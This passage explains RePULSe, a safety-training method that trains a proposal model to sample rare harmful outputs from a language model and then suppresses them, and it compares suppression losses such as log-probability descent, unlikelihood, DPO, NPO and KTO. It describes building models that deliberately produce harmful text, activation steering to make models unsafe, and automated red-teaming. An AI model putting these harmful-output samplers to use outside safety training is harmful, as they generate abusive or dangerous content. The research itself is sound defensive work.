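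Training the proposal q to produce low-reward outputs with ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(q ‖ σ), so q can end up producing only one kind of bad output. This may be acceptable when training a model to write good answers, where one good style is enough, but the suppression term doesn't act on failures that q never samples. RePULSe therefore minimises KL(σ ‖ q) instead.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) had already shown this difference experimentally in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They used several methods to train proposals for writing toxic stories, writing one-star product reviews, and filling in the text before a given continuation. The table gives KL(σ ‖ q), where lower values mean better coverage. Contrastive twist learning and distributional policy gradient, both explained below, minimise divergences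 in this direction, while PPO minimises the reverse, KL(q ‖ σ).

| Task | Contrastive twist learning | Distributional policy gradient | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Infilling | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

PPO had the worst coverage of the three on every task, although it had the lowest KL(q ‖ σ) on toxic stories. Exact samples from the target were available for training only for the infilling task, where distributional policy gradient did best. With approximate samples, contrastive twist learning did best. RePULSe has only approximate samples, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. The models were small, and the target stayed fixed during training.

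### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A language model writes from left to right, but the reward arrives at the end. To sample from σ token by token, one has to know which beginnings tend to lead to bad endings. A twist function ψ supplies this information. For a partial output, the ideal twist is the average of φ over all the ways in which the policy might complete it:

ψ(s₁…s_t) = average over completions from p of φ(finished output)

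Suppose the assistant starts its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time and with "You" 1% of the time. One in ten replies that start with "You" is an insult, compared with one in 100,000 of those that start with "Sorry". Insults score −6, as before, and all other replies score 4. At β = 1, the twist is about 40 for "You" and 0.022 for "Sorry". Multiplying each twist by the policy's probability of starting with that word shows that 95% of the target's replies begin with "You".

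Sequential Monte Carlo uses these values to focus sampling on promising beginnings. It keeps a group of partial outputs, adds a token to each, and weights each by how much the new token raised its twist. It then resamples the group in proportion to the weights, copying some partial outputs and dropping others. If one of 100 partial replies begins with "You", about 95 of the 100 will be copies of it after resampling. Plain importance sampling would finish all 100 replies before weighting any.

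A twist can also change the sampling directly. The twist-induced proposal samples each next token with probability proportional to p · ψ, so it starts 95% of its replies with "You" without any copying. These probabilities can feasibly be computed because the normalising sum runs over the vocabulary for a single token rather than over all possible outputs.

In their test on toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues used a small model trained on children's stories and the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". They set the toxicity threshold so strictly that finding one qualifying story could take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples. Importance sampling from the model itself generally found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples from the target, and the twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Adding resampling to that proposal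 neither helped nor hurt, so it is reasonable for RePULSe to omit it. The test shows that a learned sampler can find very rare outputs, but it used one prompt and a fixed model, whereas RePULSe has to handle thousands of prompts while the policy changes.

### Learning the twists

Nobody can compute the ideal twist for a real model, because that would mean averaging over every possible completion. Contrastive twist learning trains an approximation. For each position t, let π_t be the distribution over partial outputs that the current twists imply, proportional to p · ψ. The method minimises the sum over positions of KL(σ ‖ π_t), where σ here covers only the first t tokens. This gives the update

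sum over t of [ (average over σ of ∇log ψ) − (average over π_t of ∇log ψ) ]

The first average raises the twist on beginnings that are common under the true target, and the second lowers it on those common under the current approximation. When the two distributions match, the averages cancel and learning stops. Both averages have to be estimated by reweighting samples, using the rewards of the finished outputs for the first and only the current twists for the second.

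In the 2024 work, the twist was either a small addition to the policy network, which limited what it could learn, or a separate language model. The separate model made generation expensive, since both networks had to run for every token. For RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues reversed the construction. They train the proposal directly as a language model, which can start as a copy of the policy, and derive the twist from it:

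log ψ_t = log q(s_t | x, s₁…s_{t−1}) − log p(s_t | x, s₁…s_{t−1})

The log twist is thus the proposal's log-probability for the token minus the policy's. If the proposal starts 95% of its replies with "You" and the policy 1%, the twist of "You" is about 1,800 times that of "Sorry", which agrees with the direct calculation above. Only the proposal has to run during generation. The policy then scores the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

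### Equal on average, different in practice

Distributional policy gradient offers a simpler way to train q. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced it in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019). It minimises KL(σ ‖ q) over whole outputs, with the update

average over s from σ of ∇log q(s | x)

This is supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. Contrastive twist learning has the same average update when it uses RePULSe's formula for the twist. Since p does not depend on the proposal's parameters, ∇log ψ_t is ∇log q for the token at position t. Under π_t, the first t − 1 tokens come from the policy and the next one comes from the proposal. The second average in the contrastive update is therefore an average of ∇log q over tokens drawn from q, which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias a policy gradient.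 The first average, summed over positions, is the update of distributional policy gradient.

With only a few samples, the second average is rarely zero, which changes how the methods behave. Suppose the target gives probability one half to each of two bad one-word replies, A and B, and the proposal currently produces A 90% of the time. The table shows how many units of ∇log q for each reply go into the update, for two possible groups of four samples.

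| Samples | Distributional policy gradient | Contrastive twist learning |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B | A +0.25, B +0.75 | A −0.50, B +0.50 |
| A, A, A, A | A +1 | 0 |

If the group contains B, both methods shift probability towards it. If all four samples are A, their weights are equal and sum to one, so distributional policy gradient takes a full step towards A, even though the proposal already produces A too often. In the contrastive update, the same step appears in both averages and cancels.

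When A has a probability of 90%, about 66% of groups consist entirely of A. At 99%, 96% do. The average step of distributional policy gradient still points towards B, because the rare groups that contain B produce much larger steps. But many updates can pass between those groups, and each one makes B rarer. Zhao and colleagues observed this feedback loop in training, where the update reinforced the repetition when all samples for a prompt were identical. Distributional policy gradient did about as well as contrastive twist learning in their toy experiment with two-token outputs, but gave a worse trade-off between reward and bad outputs in the more realistic settings.

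The second average also reduces noise when the proposal is good. With one-word replies and a perfect proposal, the contrastive update is exactly zero in every group, while distributional policy gradient still moves the parameters randomly around the right values. In longer outputs the cancellation is only partial, because the second average takes its earlier tokens from the policy, which begins outputs differently from the target.

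Cancelling the update stops the collapse from getting worse but does not reverse it. If the proposal always produces A on a prompt, its samples provide no information about B, so any recovery has to come from training on other prompts that generalises to this one.

### The proposal's own exploration problem

KL(σ ‖ q) heavily penalises the proposal q for missing part of the target σ, but this does not guarantee coverage, because the trainer estimates the average over σ from the proposal's own samples. If the proposal never produces some kind of bad output, that kind is absent from the estimate, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The suppression term was supposed to solve this same problem for the policy.

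The problem is mildest when the policy often produces bad outputs at the start. A proposal copied from such a policy samples them early, learns to produce them more often, and can then follow the policy as it improves. The samples that Zhao and colleagues published show this. Near the end of the toy experiment, the policy typically wrote a neutral noun twice, and the proposal wrote the same noun followed by a vulgar word.

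The proposal has much less to learn from when the starting model is well behaved. If one reply in a million is an insult, the first appears after about 4,000 updates of 250 samples on average. The exponential target can shorten the search by drawing the proposal towards curt replies first. Suppose one reply in a thousand is curt, and one curt reply in a thousand is insulting. A curt reply then turns up about every four updates. Once the proposal has learned to produce curt replies, it needs about a thousand samples to find an insult instead of a million.

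Some failures have no such intermediate steps. A friendly, well-written reply that reveals another customer's address may resemble thousands of good replies, all with high rewards, and low-scoring replies of other kinds would lead the proposal away from it. When the proposal can't reach any egregious replies to a prompt, it moves towards whatever scores lowest. In RePULSe, the trained proposals gave harmful answers to harmful requests but tended to produce nonsense on harmless ones. For example, the Llama proposal listed a caulk gun among the materials for clearing a drain with a plunger.

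Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may be a greater obstacle with larger and better-trained models. Their experiments used small models and rather high KL penalties, which kept the outputs varied, and they leave methods for exploration to future work.

Some candidates come from recent research on measuring rare outputs. Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make a model unsafe. They collect safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets, and add a multiple of that difference to its activations while it generates text. This makes harmful outputs common from the first sample, without further training. With importance weights, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would find at least one harmful output in only about 5% of sets of that size.

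They also keep the proposal close to the original model. They mix the two models' probabilities at every token, which guarantees that the proposal can still produce any output the original can. They also use the steered model to generate only the opening, then switch to the original. After the switch, p/q is one for every token, so the rest of a long output adds no noise to the weights. The cross-entropy method, a search procedure, selects the steering strength, the degree of mixing and the switching point using 10% of the queries.

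Starting RePULSe's proposal from a steered copy of the policy could give it bad outputs to learn from immediately. This is a conjecture, since Angell and colleagues tested steering for measurement on fixed models. The approach would also share a weakness of stored negatives, because someone must first collect examples of the relevant harm to find the steering direction.

Other samplers don't need a separate unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses information inside the original model to identify promising partial responses, then samples more continuations from those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sampler that starts from a complete text and repeatedly proposes edits, accepting or rejecting each one, so that the text can move gradually towards the rare event. Both samplers must search again whenever the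 model changes, which is tolerable for an occasional evaluation but takes a lot of compute at every training step. A learned proposal can instead reuse what it found at earlier steps.

### Bad outputs and bad prompts

Most work on provoking failures searches for prompts. Automated red-teaming trains one language model to write prompts that make another misbehave, and gradient-based attacks adjust a string of tokens until the model complies. RePULSe instead keeps the prompt fixed and searches among the possible replies, so it finds different problems. For example, it can find an insult that a customer who asks politely about a parcel would receive once in a million conversations. A prompt search may show that a strange suffix makes an insult likely, but that is little evidence about how the model would answer the polite customer. RePULSe cannot find such a suffix unless someone has put it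 in the training prompts.

The searches can complement each other. Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts, and they point out that once someone has found an adversarial prompt, a proposal can produce more bad replies to it. Covering different wordings of a request matters even without an adversary. Angell and colleagues found that harmlessly rephrasing a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so suppressing an answer to one wording may leave it much more likely under another.

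*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, and this applies to both kinds of search. A failure is useful for training as soon as the proposal finds it, but the trainer still needs p/q to weight it.

### Keeping a model that writes harmful text

Training a proposal deliberately produces a model that tends to produce harmful outputs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if it were released, leaked or stolen. They consider the risk from their own small models limited, and note that the proposal becomes somewhat less harmful as the policy improves, since σ follows the policy.

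The method gives attackers little new ability. Anyone who can train a model with reinforcement learning can reverse the sign of the reward, and the 2024 work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo already warned that "a single sign change" could turn a sampler of harmless text into one of harmful text. But RePULSe trains a model to produce low-reward outputs as a routine part of safety training, at the developer's expense and starting from the developer's best policy, so an attacker who steals that model doesn't have to train one.

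The proposal has no role once the policy is deployed, so a developer can delete it at the end of training. The checkpoints that training runs usually save and the proposal's logged outputs need to be deleted too. Keeping the proposal would make it easier to resume suppression after a later update to the policy, but the developer would then have to guard it at least as closely as the policy.

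## Choosing the loss that lowers their probability

Once the sampler supplies bad outputs and their weights, the trainer needs a loss that lowers the policy's probability of producing those outputs. RePULSe works with any such loss. Zhao and colleagues chose the simplest, the output's log-probability, after considering unlikelihood and a version of REINFORCE. These losses differ in how strongly they suppress an output that is already rare and in which other outputs gain the probability they remove.

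### Log-probability descent

Log-probability descent, the form of the suppression term used so far, goes by the name of gradient ascent in research on unlearning, because it climbs the usual training loss. An output's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single token is enough to show the effect. If token y has the logit z_y, then

log p(y) = z_y − log( sum over v of exp(z_v) )

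The slope of this in the logit z_v is 1 − p(v) if v is y itself, and −p(v) for any other token. Descent moves the other way, so a step of size one gives

change in z_v = p(v) − 1 if v = y, and p(v) otherwise

The table applies one such step to three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Token | Logit change when suppressing the commonest | New probability | Logit change when suppressing the rarest | New probability |
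|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest (0.9) | −0.10 | 0.882 | +0.90 | 0.956 |
| Middle (0.09) | +0.09 | 0.107 | +0.09 | 0.043 |
| Rarest (0.01) | +0.01 | 0.011 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Suppressing the most common token spreads probability over the other two, but suppressing the rarest sharpens the distribution, because nearly all of the increase goes to the most common token. The middle token loses half its probability even though it was not suppressed, and after three such steps it is down to 0.7%. If it is as good as the most common token, policy gradient does not push its probability back up, though the KL penalty does. Sharpening is the expected result, since the suppression term is meant for rare outputs.

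Lowering log p reduces the suppressed token's own logit by 1 − p, so a token the model was almost certain to write barely moves. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since training can penalise a mistake without erasing the ordinary grammar around it. Their formula has an extra factor of p(y) because they lower the probability itself rather than its logarithm. For a token with probability 0.01, that cuts the change from 0.99 to 0.0099. The same factor makes ordinary policy gradient weak on rare outputs, so a suppression term that lowered p instead of log p would lose its advantage over policy gradient on those outputs.

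### Unlikelihood

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss for an unwanted token c is

−log(1 − p(c))

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), falls to zero as the unwanted token's probability p does. Its gradient is ∇p/(1 − p). Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, this is the gradient of log-probability descent multiplied by p/(1 − p), a factor of 9 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. A gradient step on the logits therefore lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to p under unlikelihood, which acts most strongly on probable tokens, and in proportion to 1 − p under log-probability descent, which acts most strongly on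 improbable ones.

A loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens suits repetition, because a model that always picks its most likely token will stop repeating a token once another becomes more likely. In one version of the method, Welleck and colleagues had the model write a continuation, then penalised every token in a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates reduced repetition substantially.

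For outputs that are already rare, Zhao and colleagues expected unlikelihood to do worse. They thought it might learn faster at the start of training, but they did not test it. The earlier model with two outputs supports their expectation. If σ puts all its weight on the bad output, unlikelihood contributes −αp to the movement of θ instead of −α(1−p), and for small p the equation becomes

dp/dt ≈ −(1 + α) · p²

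The decay is again slow, at 1/t, and only slightly faster than before. At α = 0.1, the last tenfold reduction in the earlier table takes about 818,000 time units, compared with 900,000 for policy gradient alone and 23 for log-probability descent.

Longer outputs complicate this, since the factor p/(1−p) applies to each token separately. A reply of 20 tokens that each have a probability of one half occurs about once in a million samples, yet the factor is 1 at every position and the two losses act equally. Unlikelihood is weak when an output owes its rarity to a few improbable tokens. Suppose the shop's assistant produces the insult "You are useless" with these token probabilities:

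| Token | Probability | Change in its logit, log-probability descent | Change in its logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| are | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| useless | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.10 |

Unlikelihood would mainly train the assistant not to write "are" after "You". Log-probability descent would have little effect on "are", but it would strongly reduce the probability of "You", which also begins many polite replies. Welleck and colleagues could avoid such damage because they knew which tokens were repeats. A reward model that scores whole replies doesn't identify which tokens to penalize.

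*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) raises another objection, to the original use of unlikelihood alongside ordinary likelihood training on the correct next token. Normally the push on the correct token weakens as its probability grows, so learning settles down. The paper shows that the push instead strengthens as the correct token's probability grows whenever the unwanted token's probability is above 1/(α+1), which is one half at α = 1. The objection looks minor, because the push still has the right direction and behaves normally again once the unwanted token's probability falls below that level.

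### REINFORCE on bad samples

Zhao and colleagues first used REINFORCE for suppression too. They drew samples from σ, used the samples' average reward as the baseline, and updated the policy as usual. This worked poorly because nearly all the samples were bad. Those above average were only less bad than the rest, but the update still made them more likely, so the policy quickly learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst.

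A higher baseline prevents this. The table shows the advantages of three equally weighted samples from σ, first with their average of −6 as the baseline, and then with a baseline of 4, roughly the score of the policy's ordinary replies.

| Reward | Advantage, baseline −6 | Advantage, baseline 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2 | −8 | −10 |
| −6 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| −8 | −2 | −12 | −10 |

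With the higher baseline, the update pushes all three outputs down. The difference is the same in every row, so raising the baseline amounts to adding a fixed amount of log-probability descent. In general, if r̄ is the average reward over σ and b is any other baseline,

average over σ of [ (r − b) · ∇log p ] = average over σ of [ (r − r̄) · ∇log p ] − (b − r̄) · average over σ of ∇log p

The first term on the right is the failed method. The second is log-probability descent with a weight of b − r̄, which is 10 in the example. Zhao and colleagues concluded that they might as well use log-probability descent directly.

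The baseline changes the average update here because the samples do not come from the policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same point about off-policy training in general, meaning training on outputs from another model or an older version of the policy.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied the opposite shift, lowering the baseline by a constant. This adds supervised fine-tuning on the sampled outputs, which keeps the policy close to them. They connected this with pessimism, which in reinforcement learning from fixed data means avoiding whatever the data covers poorly. Raising the baseline instead drives the policy away from the sampled outputs, which is desirable if they are bad.

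Their analysis also helps explain why the attempt failed. They bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one when the objective is a KL-penalised return and the baseline is the samples' average. The bound requires samples that cover everything any candidate policy might produce. Samples from σ cover little except bad outputs, so subtracting their average only compares bad outputs with each other.

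The baseline's value can matter even when the samples come from the current policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that raising the baseline moves weight from successes to failures. If 90% of answers are right, raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the weight on each right answer from 0.10 to 0.05 and on each wrong answer from −0.90 to −0.95. The expected gradient stays the same, but training runs estimate it from finite samples. In the small simulated environments of *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), policies trained with low constant baselines tended to lose entropy faster and get stuck on inferior choices. A low baseline gives nearly every sampled action a positive weight, so actions that happen to be sampled early become more likely to be sampled again.

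In a preliminary test, Zhao and colleagues set b for each prompt to the average reward of the policy's own samples. This performed about as well as log-probability descent. Weighting by reward should in theory protect good outputs that the proposal samples, but they think this makes little difference because the importance weights already give such outputs almost no influence. The weighting could matter more for the earlier prompt whose replies score 5 and 4. With a baseline of 4.5, the worse reply receives an advantage of only −0.5, while log-probability descent pushes it down as hard as it would push down an insult. However, b − r̄ depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same α has different effects with different reward models.

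### Targeted negative training

None of these losses specifies where the removed probability should go. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that unlikelihood has the same value whether the model spreads that probability over all the other tokens or puts it on one arbitrary token. When they trained with negative losses alone, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. In RePULSe, the policy-gradient term and the KL penalty have to prevent this.

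Targeted negative training sets the desired distribution in advance:

1. Generate outputs from the original model and mark the unwanted tokens.
2. At each marked position, take the original model's next-token probabilities, set the marked token's to zero, and divide the others by their sum. At every other position, keep the original probabilities.
3. Train the model to match these distributions by minimising a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

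Step 2 gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that never produce the marked token, measured by the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old. Removing the least likely of the three tokens leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091, so the most likely token is still ten times as likely as the middle one. A single step of log-probability descent raised that ratio to more than 22.

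Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 220-million-parameter T5 model that they had trained to reply to online comments. The table compares versions that cut the rate of toxic replies by at least three quarters. BLEU measures overlap with the original model's replies, and a score of 100 means the replies are identical. The last two columns count obvious defects in the test outputs.

| Loss on marked tokens | Toxic replies | BLEU | Word repeats | Stray question marks |
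|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Log-probability descent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, forward KL | 1.9% | 61.1 | 33 | 3 |
| Targeted, reverse KL | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

"Forward" here means the divergence from the desired distribution to the model's, and "reverse" means the divergence from the model's distribution to the desired one. On the unmarked tokens, log-probability descent and unlikelihood used ordinary likelihood training, while both targeted versions matched the original distribution.

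The targeted versions removed as much toxicity with far less damage. This result calls for some caution because the same automatic classifier marked the tokens for training and counted the toxic replies afterwards. The advantage was smaller when the task was to remove invented names and facts from summaries. With a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, targeted training had difficulty removing more than half of these errors. The other two losses removed more of them but caused many more defects.

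These experiments provide little evidence about rare outputs. The models always generated the most likely next token, so every marked token was one the model had ranked highest. Log-probability descent pushes such tokens down least, while unlikelihood pushes them down most.

The gradient gives reason to expect trouble with rare tokens. At the start of training, the forward version changes each logit by the desired probability minus the current one. If the marked token has probability p, its logit changes by −p, and the logit of any other token v changes by p(v) · p/(1−p). Unlikelihood makes exactly the same changes, so the forward version begins with the same weakness. The reverse version is stronger. Zhang and colleagues keep its divergence finite by replacing the zero in the desired distribution with about one in a million. The reverse version then lowers the logit of a marked token with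 probability 0.01 by about 0.09, which is nine times the change under the forward version but less than a tenth of the change under log-probability descent.

Targeted negative training also needs someone to mark individual tokens, whereas a reward model scores whole replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that existing methods for turning judgements of whole outputs into guidance for each token could provide this information. The desired probability of a token would be its original probability times the chance that a reply continuing from it is acceptable, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tokens sum to one. In the earlier example, the assistant began 1% of its replies with "You", and one in ten of those was an insult. The smallest change that removes the insults therefore lowers "You" only from 1% to about 0.9%, and makes the rest of the correction later in the reply. For the threshold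 target, a twist function estimates the chance that a partial reply will end badly, which this calculation needs. Whether such estimates would be accurate enough is an open question.

Rescaling has its own risk, because it also raises the probability of any bad token that nobody marked. If the most common token and the middle token in the example are both insults, and only the most common one is marked, the middle one rises from 9% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose marking more tokens as developers find them, who can add them in later rounds because setting probabilities to zero gives the same result in any order.

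### Comparing the losses

The last two columns of the table show how far a step of size one lowers a bad token's logit, before multiplication by α.

| Loss | Lower bound | When the push ends | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability descent | None | When the sampler stops supplying the output | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | Zero | Fades in proportion to p | 0.9 | 0.01 |
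| REINFORCE, high baseline | None | When samples score as well as the baseline | 0.1 × reward shortfall | 0.99 × reward shortfall |
| Targeted, forward KL | Zero | When the model matches the desired distribution | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Targeted, reverse KL | Zero | When the model matches the desired distribution | 1.4 | 0.09 |

When a model trains only on its own errors, the updates stop once it no longer makes any, which Zhu and colleagues count as protection against overfitting. A trained proposal removes that protection, and log-probability descent then continues at full strength no matter how rare the output has become.

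A loss has no lower bound if its gradient on an output's logit doesn't shrink as the output becomes rarer. Each tenfold drop in the output's probability lowers its logit by about 2.3 and reduces the loss by a fixed amount, without end. At α = 0.1, cutting a bad output from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the combined loss by 0.23. If the output scores 10 points below the others, the same cut raises the average reward by only about 0.00001. Training can therefore give up a noticeable amount of average quality for a reduction that no user would detect, and in bad cases the policy collapses.

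Bounded losses avoid this because their push weakens as an output becomes rare. The push can weaken much more gradually with negative preference optimisation, which is one of the preference objectives, than with unlikelihood. For failures that are still common, unlikelihood or targeted negative training looks like the better choice. For failures that are already rare, log-probability descent is the only one of these losses with both a strong push and published results in RePULSe's setting beyond a preliminary test. Nothing in that loss limits the push, so the suppression weight and the KL penalty have to.

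## How the suppression term relates to DPO and other preference objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also lowers the log-probability of bad outputs, but it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone preferred answer w to answer l. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is derived from DPO, drops the preferred answer and could serve as a suppression term.

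### The DPO gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalised return that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. The policy with the highest expected return is

p*(s | x) = p₀(s | x) · exp(r(s)/κ) / Z

This has the form of the exponential target with the sign of the reward reversed and the reference model in place of the current policy. Solving for the reward gives

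r(s) = κ · log( p*(s | x) / p₀(s | x) ) + κ · log Z

In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human preferences, the probability that someone prefers w to l is S(r(w) − r(l)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two answers share a prompt, so log Z cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy being trained, p, in place of p* and maximised the probability of the recorded preferences. Leaving out the prompt, the loss for one pair is

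L_DPO = −log S(m), with m = κ · [ log( p(w)/p₀(w) ) − log( p(l)/p₀(l) ) ]

The slope of −log S(m) in m is −S(−m), so gradient descent moves the parameters along

κ · S(−m) · ∇log p(w) − κ · S(−m) · ∇log p(l)

The first half raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, and the second half is log-probability descent on the rejected one. Both are weighted by S(−m), which grows as the model ranks the pair more wrongly. At κ = 0.1, the weight is 0.88 if training has shifted the log-odds by 20 towards the rejected answer, and 0.12 if it has shifted them as far towards the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

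"Ranking" here means the change in the model's relative preference between the two answers since the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model was already a million times likelier to write the preferred answer. If each answer has its own logit, a step lowers the rejected answer's logit by κ · S(−m), however rare that answer is. DPO therefore lowers the logit of a one-in-a-million insult as much as that of a common curt reply, if the insult is in the data.

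### DPO beside the combined objective

In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it, the rejected answers come from a dataset sampled from the reference model before training. RePULSe instead draws its negatives from a proposal that changes with the policy.

The two methods also weight the negatives differently. A single recorded preference shows which answer was worse but not by how much, so DPO starts both an insult and a slightly clumsy sentence at a weight of 0.5. Under the exponential target at β = 1, an insult that scores −6 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally likely reply that scores 4.

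DPO and RePULSe both use the reference model. DPO compares the policy's probability for each answer with the reference model's, and its updates shrink as the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise. RePULSe uses the reference model in a KL penalty on outputs sampled from the policy. This penalty limits changes to the probabilities of common outputs, but does little to limit the suppression of an output that the policy now rarely produces.

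Finally, DPO's raising and lowering terms use the same pair of answers and have equal weight, whereas RePULSe's two terms use separate samples and α sets their balance. DPO's pairing protects whatever the two answers share. Suppose the shop's assistant has the rejected answer "You are useless" and the preferred answer "You are due a refund". The gradients for "You are" are identical in both terms and cancel, so training acts only on what follows. Log-probability descent on the insult alone would have acted most strongly on "You". However, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, the preferred answer can also lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more (a problem known as likelihood displacement).

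### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed the preferred answer from DPO. The quantity m is then −κ · log( p(l)/p₀(l) ), and because −log S(−z) equals log(1 + e^z), the loss for a bad output s becomes

L_NPO = (2/κ) · log( 1 + ( p(s)/p₀(s) )^κ )

Here κ, the inverse temperature, controls how soon the push fades. The gradient is W · ∇log p(s), with

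W = 2 / ( 1 + ( p₀(s)/p(s) )^κ )

Log-probability descent has the same gradient as NPO but with W fixed at 1, and NPO approaches it as κ approaches zero. The table shows the multiplier at κ = 0.1.

| Fall in log-probability since the reference model | How many times rarer | NPO | Log-probability descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.24 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.013 | 1 |

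The fall is summed over all the tokens in a reply. A fall of 20 averages 1 per token in a 20-token reply but 0.2 per token in a 100-token reply, so the same κ weakens the push on longer replies after a smaller average change per token.

For the two-output model from the first section, suppose the reference model gives the bad output a probability of 0.01 and training has already cut that probability to 0.00001. With α = 0.1 and a perfect supply of bad outputs, the next tenfold reduction takes the following number of time units.

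| Added loss | Time units |
|---|---|
| None (policy gradient alone) | 900,000 |
| Unlikelihood | 818,000 |
| NPO, κ = 1 | 43,000 |
| NPO, κ = 0.1 | 37 |
| Log-probability descent | 23 |

κ matters so much because W is close to 2(p/p₀)^κ once the output is rare. At κ = 1, the push shrinks in proportion to p, and the slow 1/t decay returns. At κ = 0.1, p eventually falls as 1/t¹⁰. NPO with a small κ therefore keeps most of the speed of log-probability descent over the range that matters for deployment, and its loss cannot go below zero.

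Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under log-probability descent, but logarithmically under NPO.

They also compared the losses on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Llama-2-7B-chat first learned all the biographies and then had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They compared the result with a model trained without the biographies to be forgotten. With log-probability descent, the quality of forgetting on the 1% task peaked at the sixth update and then collapsed, and the model eventually wrote gibberish. Adding ordinary training on the remaining biographies did not prevent this. One likely reason is that a suppression loss with no lower bound can outweigh the ordinary loss, a point Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi make about the same combination.

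On the 10% task, NPO with that extra training was the only method that made the model forget successfully while largely preserving its other abilities. The alternatives included DPO and KTO. Models trained with the DPO versions tended to answer "I don't know" even to common-sense questions.

"Successfully" here means only that a statistical test found no significant difference from the model trained without the biographies, which is weaker than showing that the two models behave alike. The model had also just learned to reproduce the biographies, so the experiment is evidence that NPO is stable, not that it works on rare outputs.

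NPO would fit into RePULSe without changing the sampler, but the trainer would need one more pass of the reference model over the proposal's samples. An output that training had made more common would get a multiplier between 1 and 2, so NPO would also respond to new failures. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the combination would beat log-probability descent. The most similar method is NOPO, from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which applies NPO to wrong answers that the policy itself generates.

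### Unpaired labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs only single answers with a label of good or bad. For a bad answer, the parameters move along

−λ · κ · g · (1 − g) · ∇log p(s), with g = S( κ · [ log( p(s)/p₀(s) ) − z₀ ] )

The sign is reversed for a good answer. Good and bad answers have separate weights λ, so a developer can suppress bad answers more strongly without also reinforcing good ones more strongly, much as with α. The reference point z₀ is a rough estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, and all the answers in a small batch share it.

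The product g(1 − g) is largest when the answer is at the reference point. At κ = 0.1, the push falls to 42% of its maximum when the log-probability ratio is 20 below that point and to 2.7% when it is 50 below. It fades slightly more slowly than NPO's. But the push also falls to 2.7% when the ratio is 50 above the reference point, which can happen with long answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, because an example that training keeps moving the wrong way may be mislabeled. For suppression it's a drawback, since KTO would barely push down a real failure that training had made far more common. NPO's multiplier would be close to 2 in that case.

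KTO can work with far more bad examples than good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers when training Llama-7B and raised the weight on the remaining ones to 13.33, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. They generally recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, but suggest that the reverse may work better for preventing toxicity. The experiments measured average quality, through win rates and benchmark scores, so they do not show which balance is best for removing rare failures.

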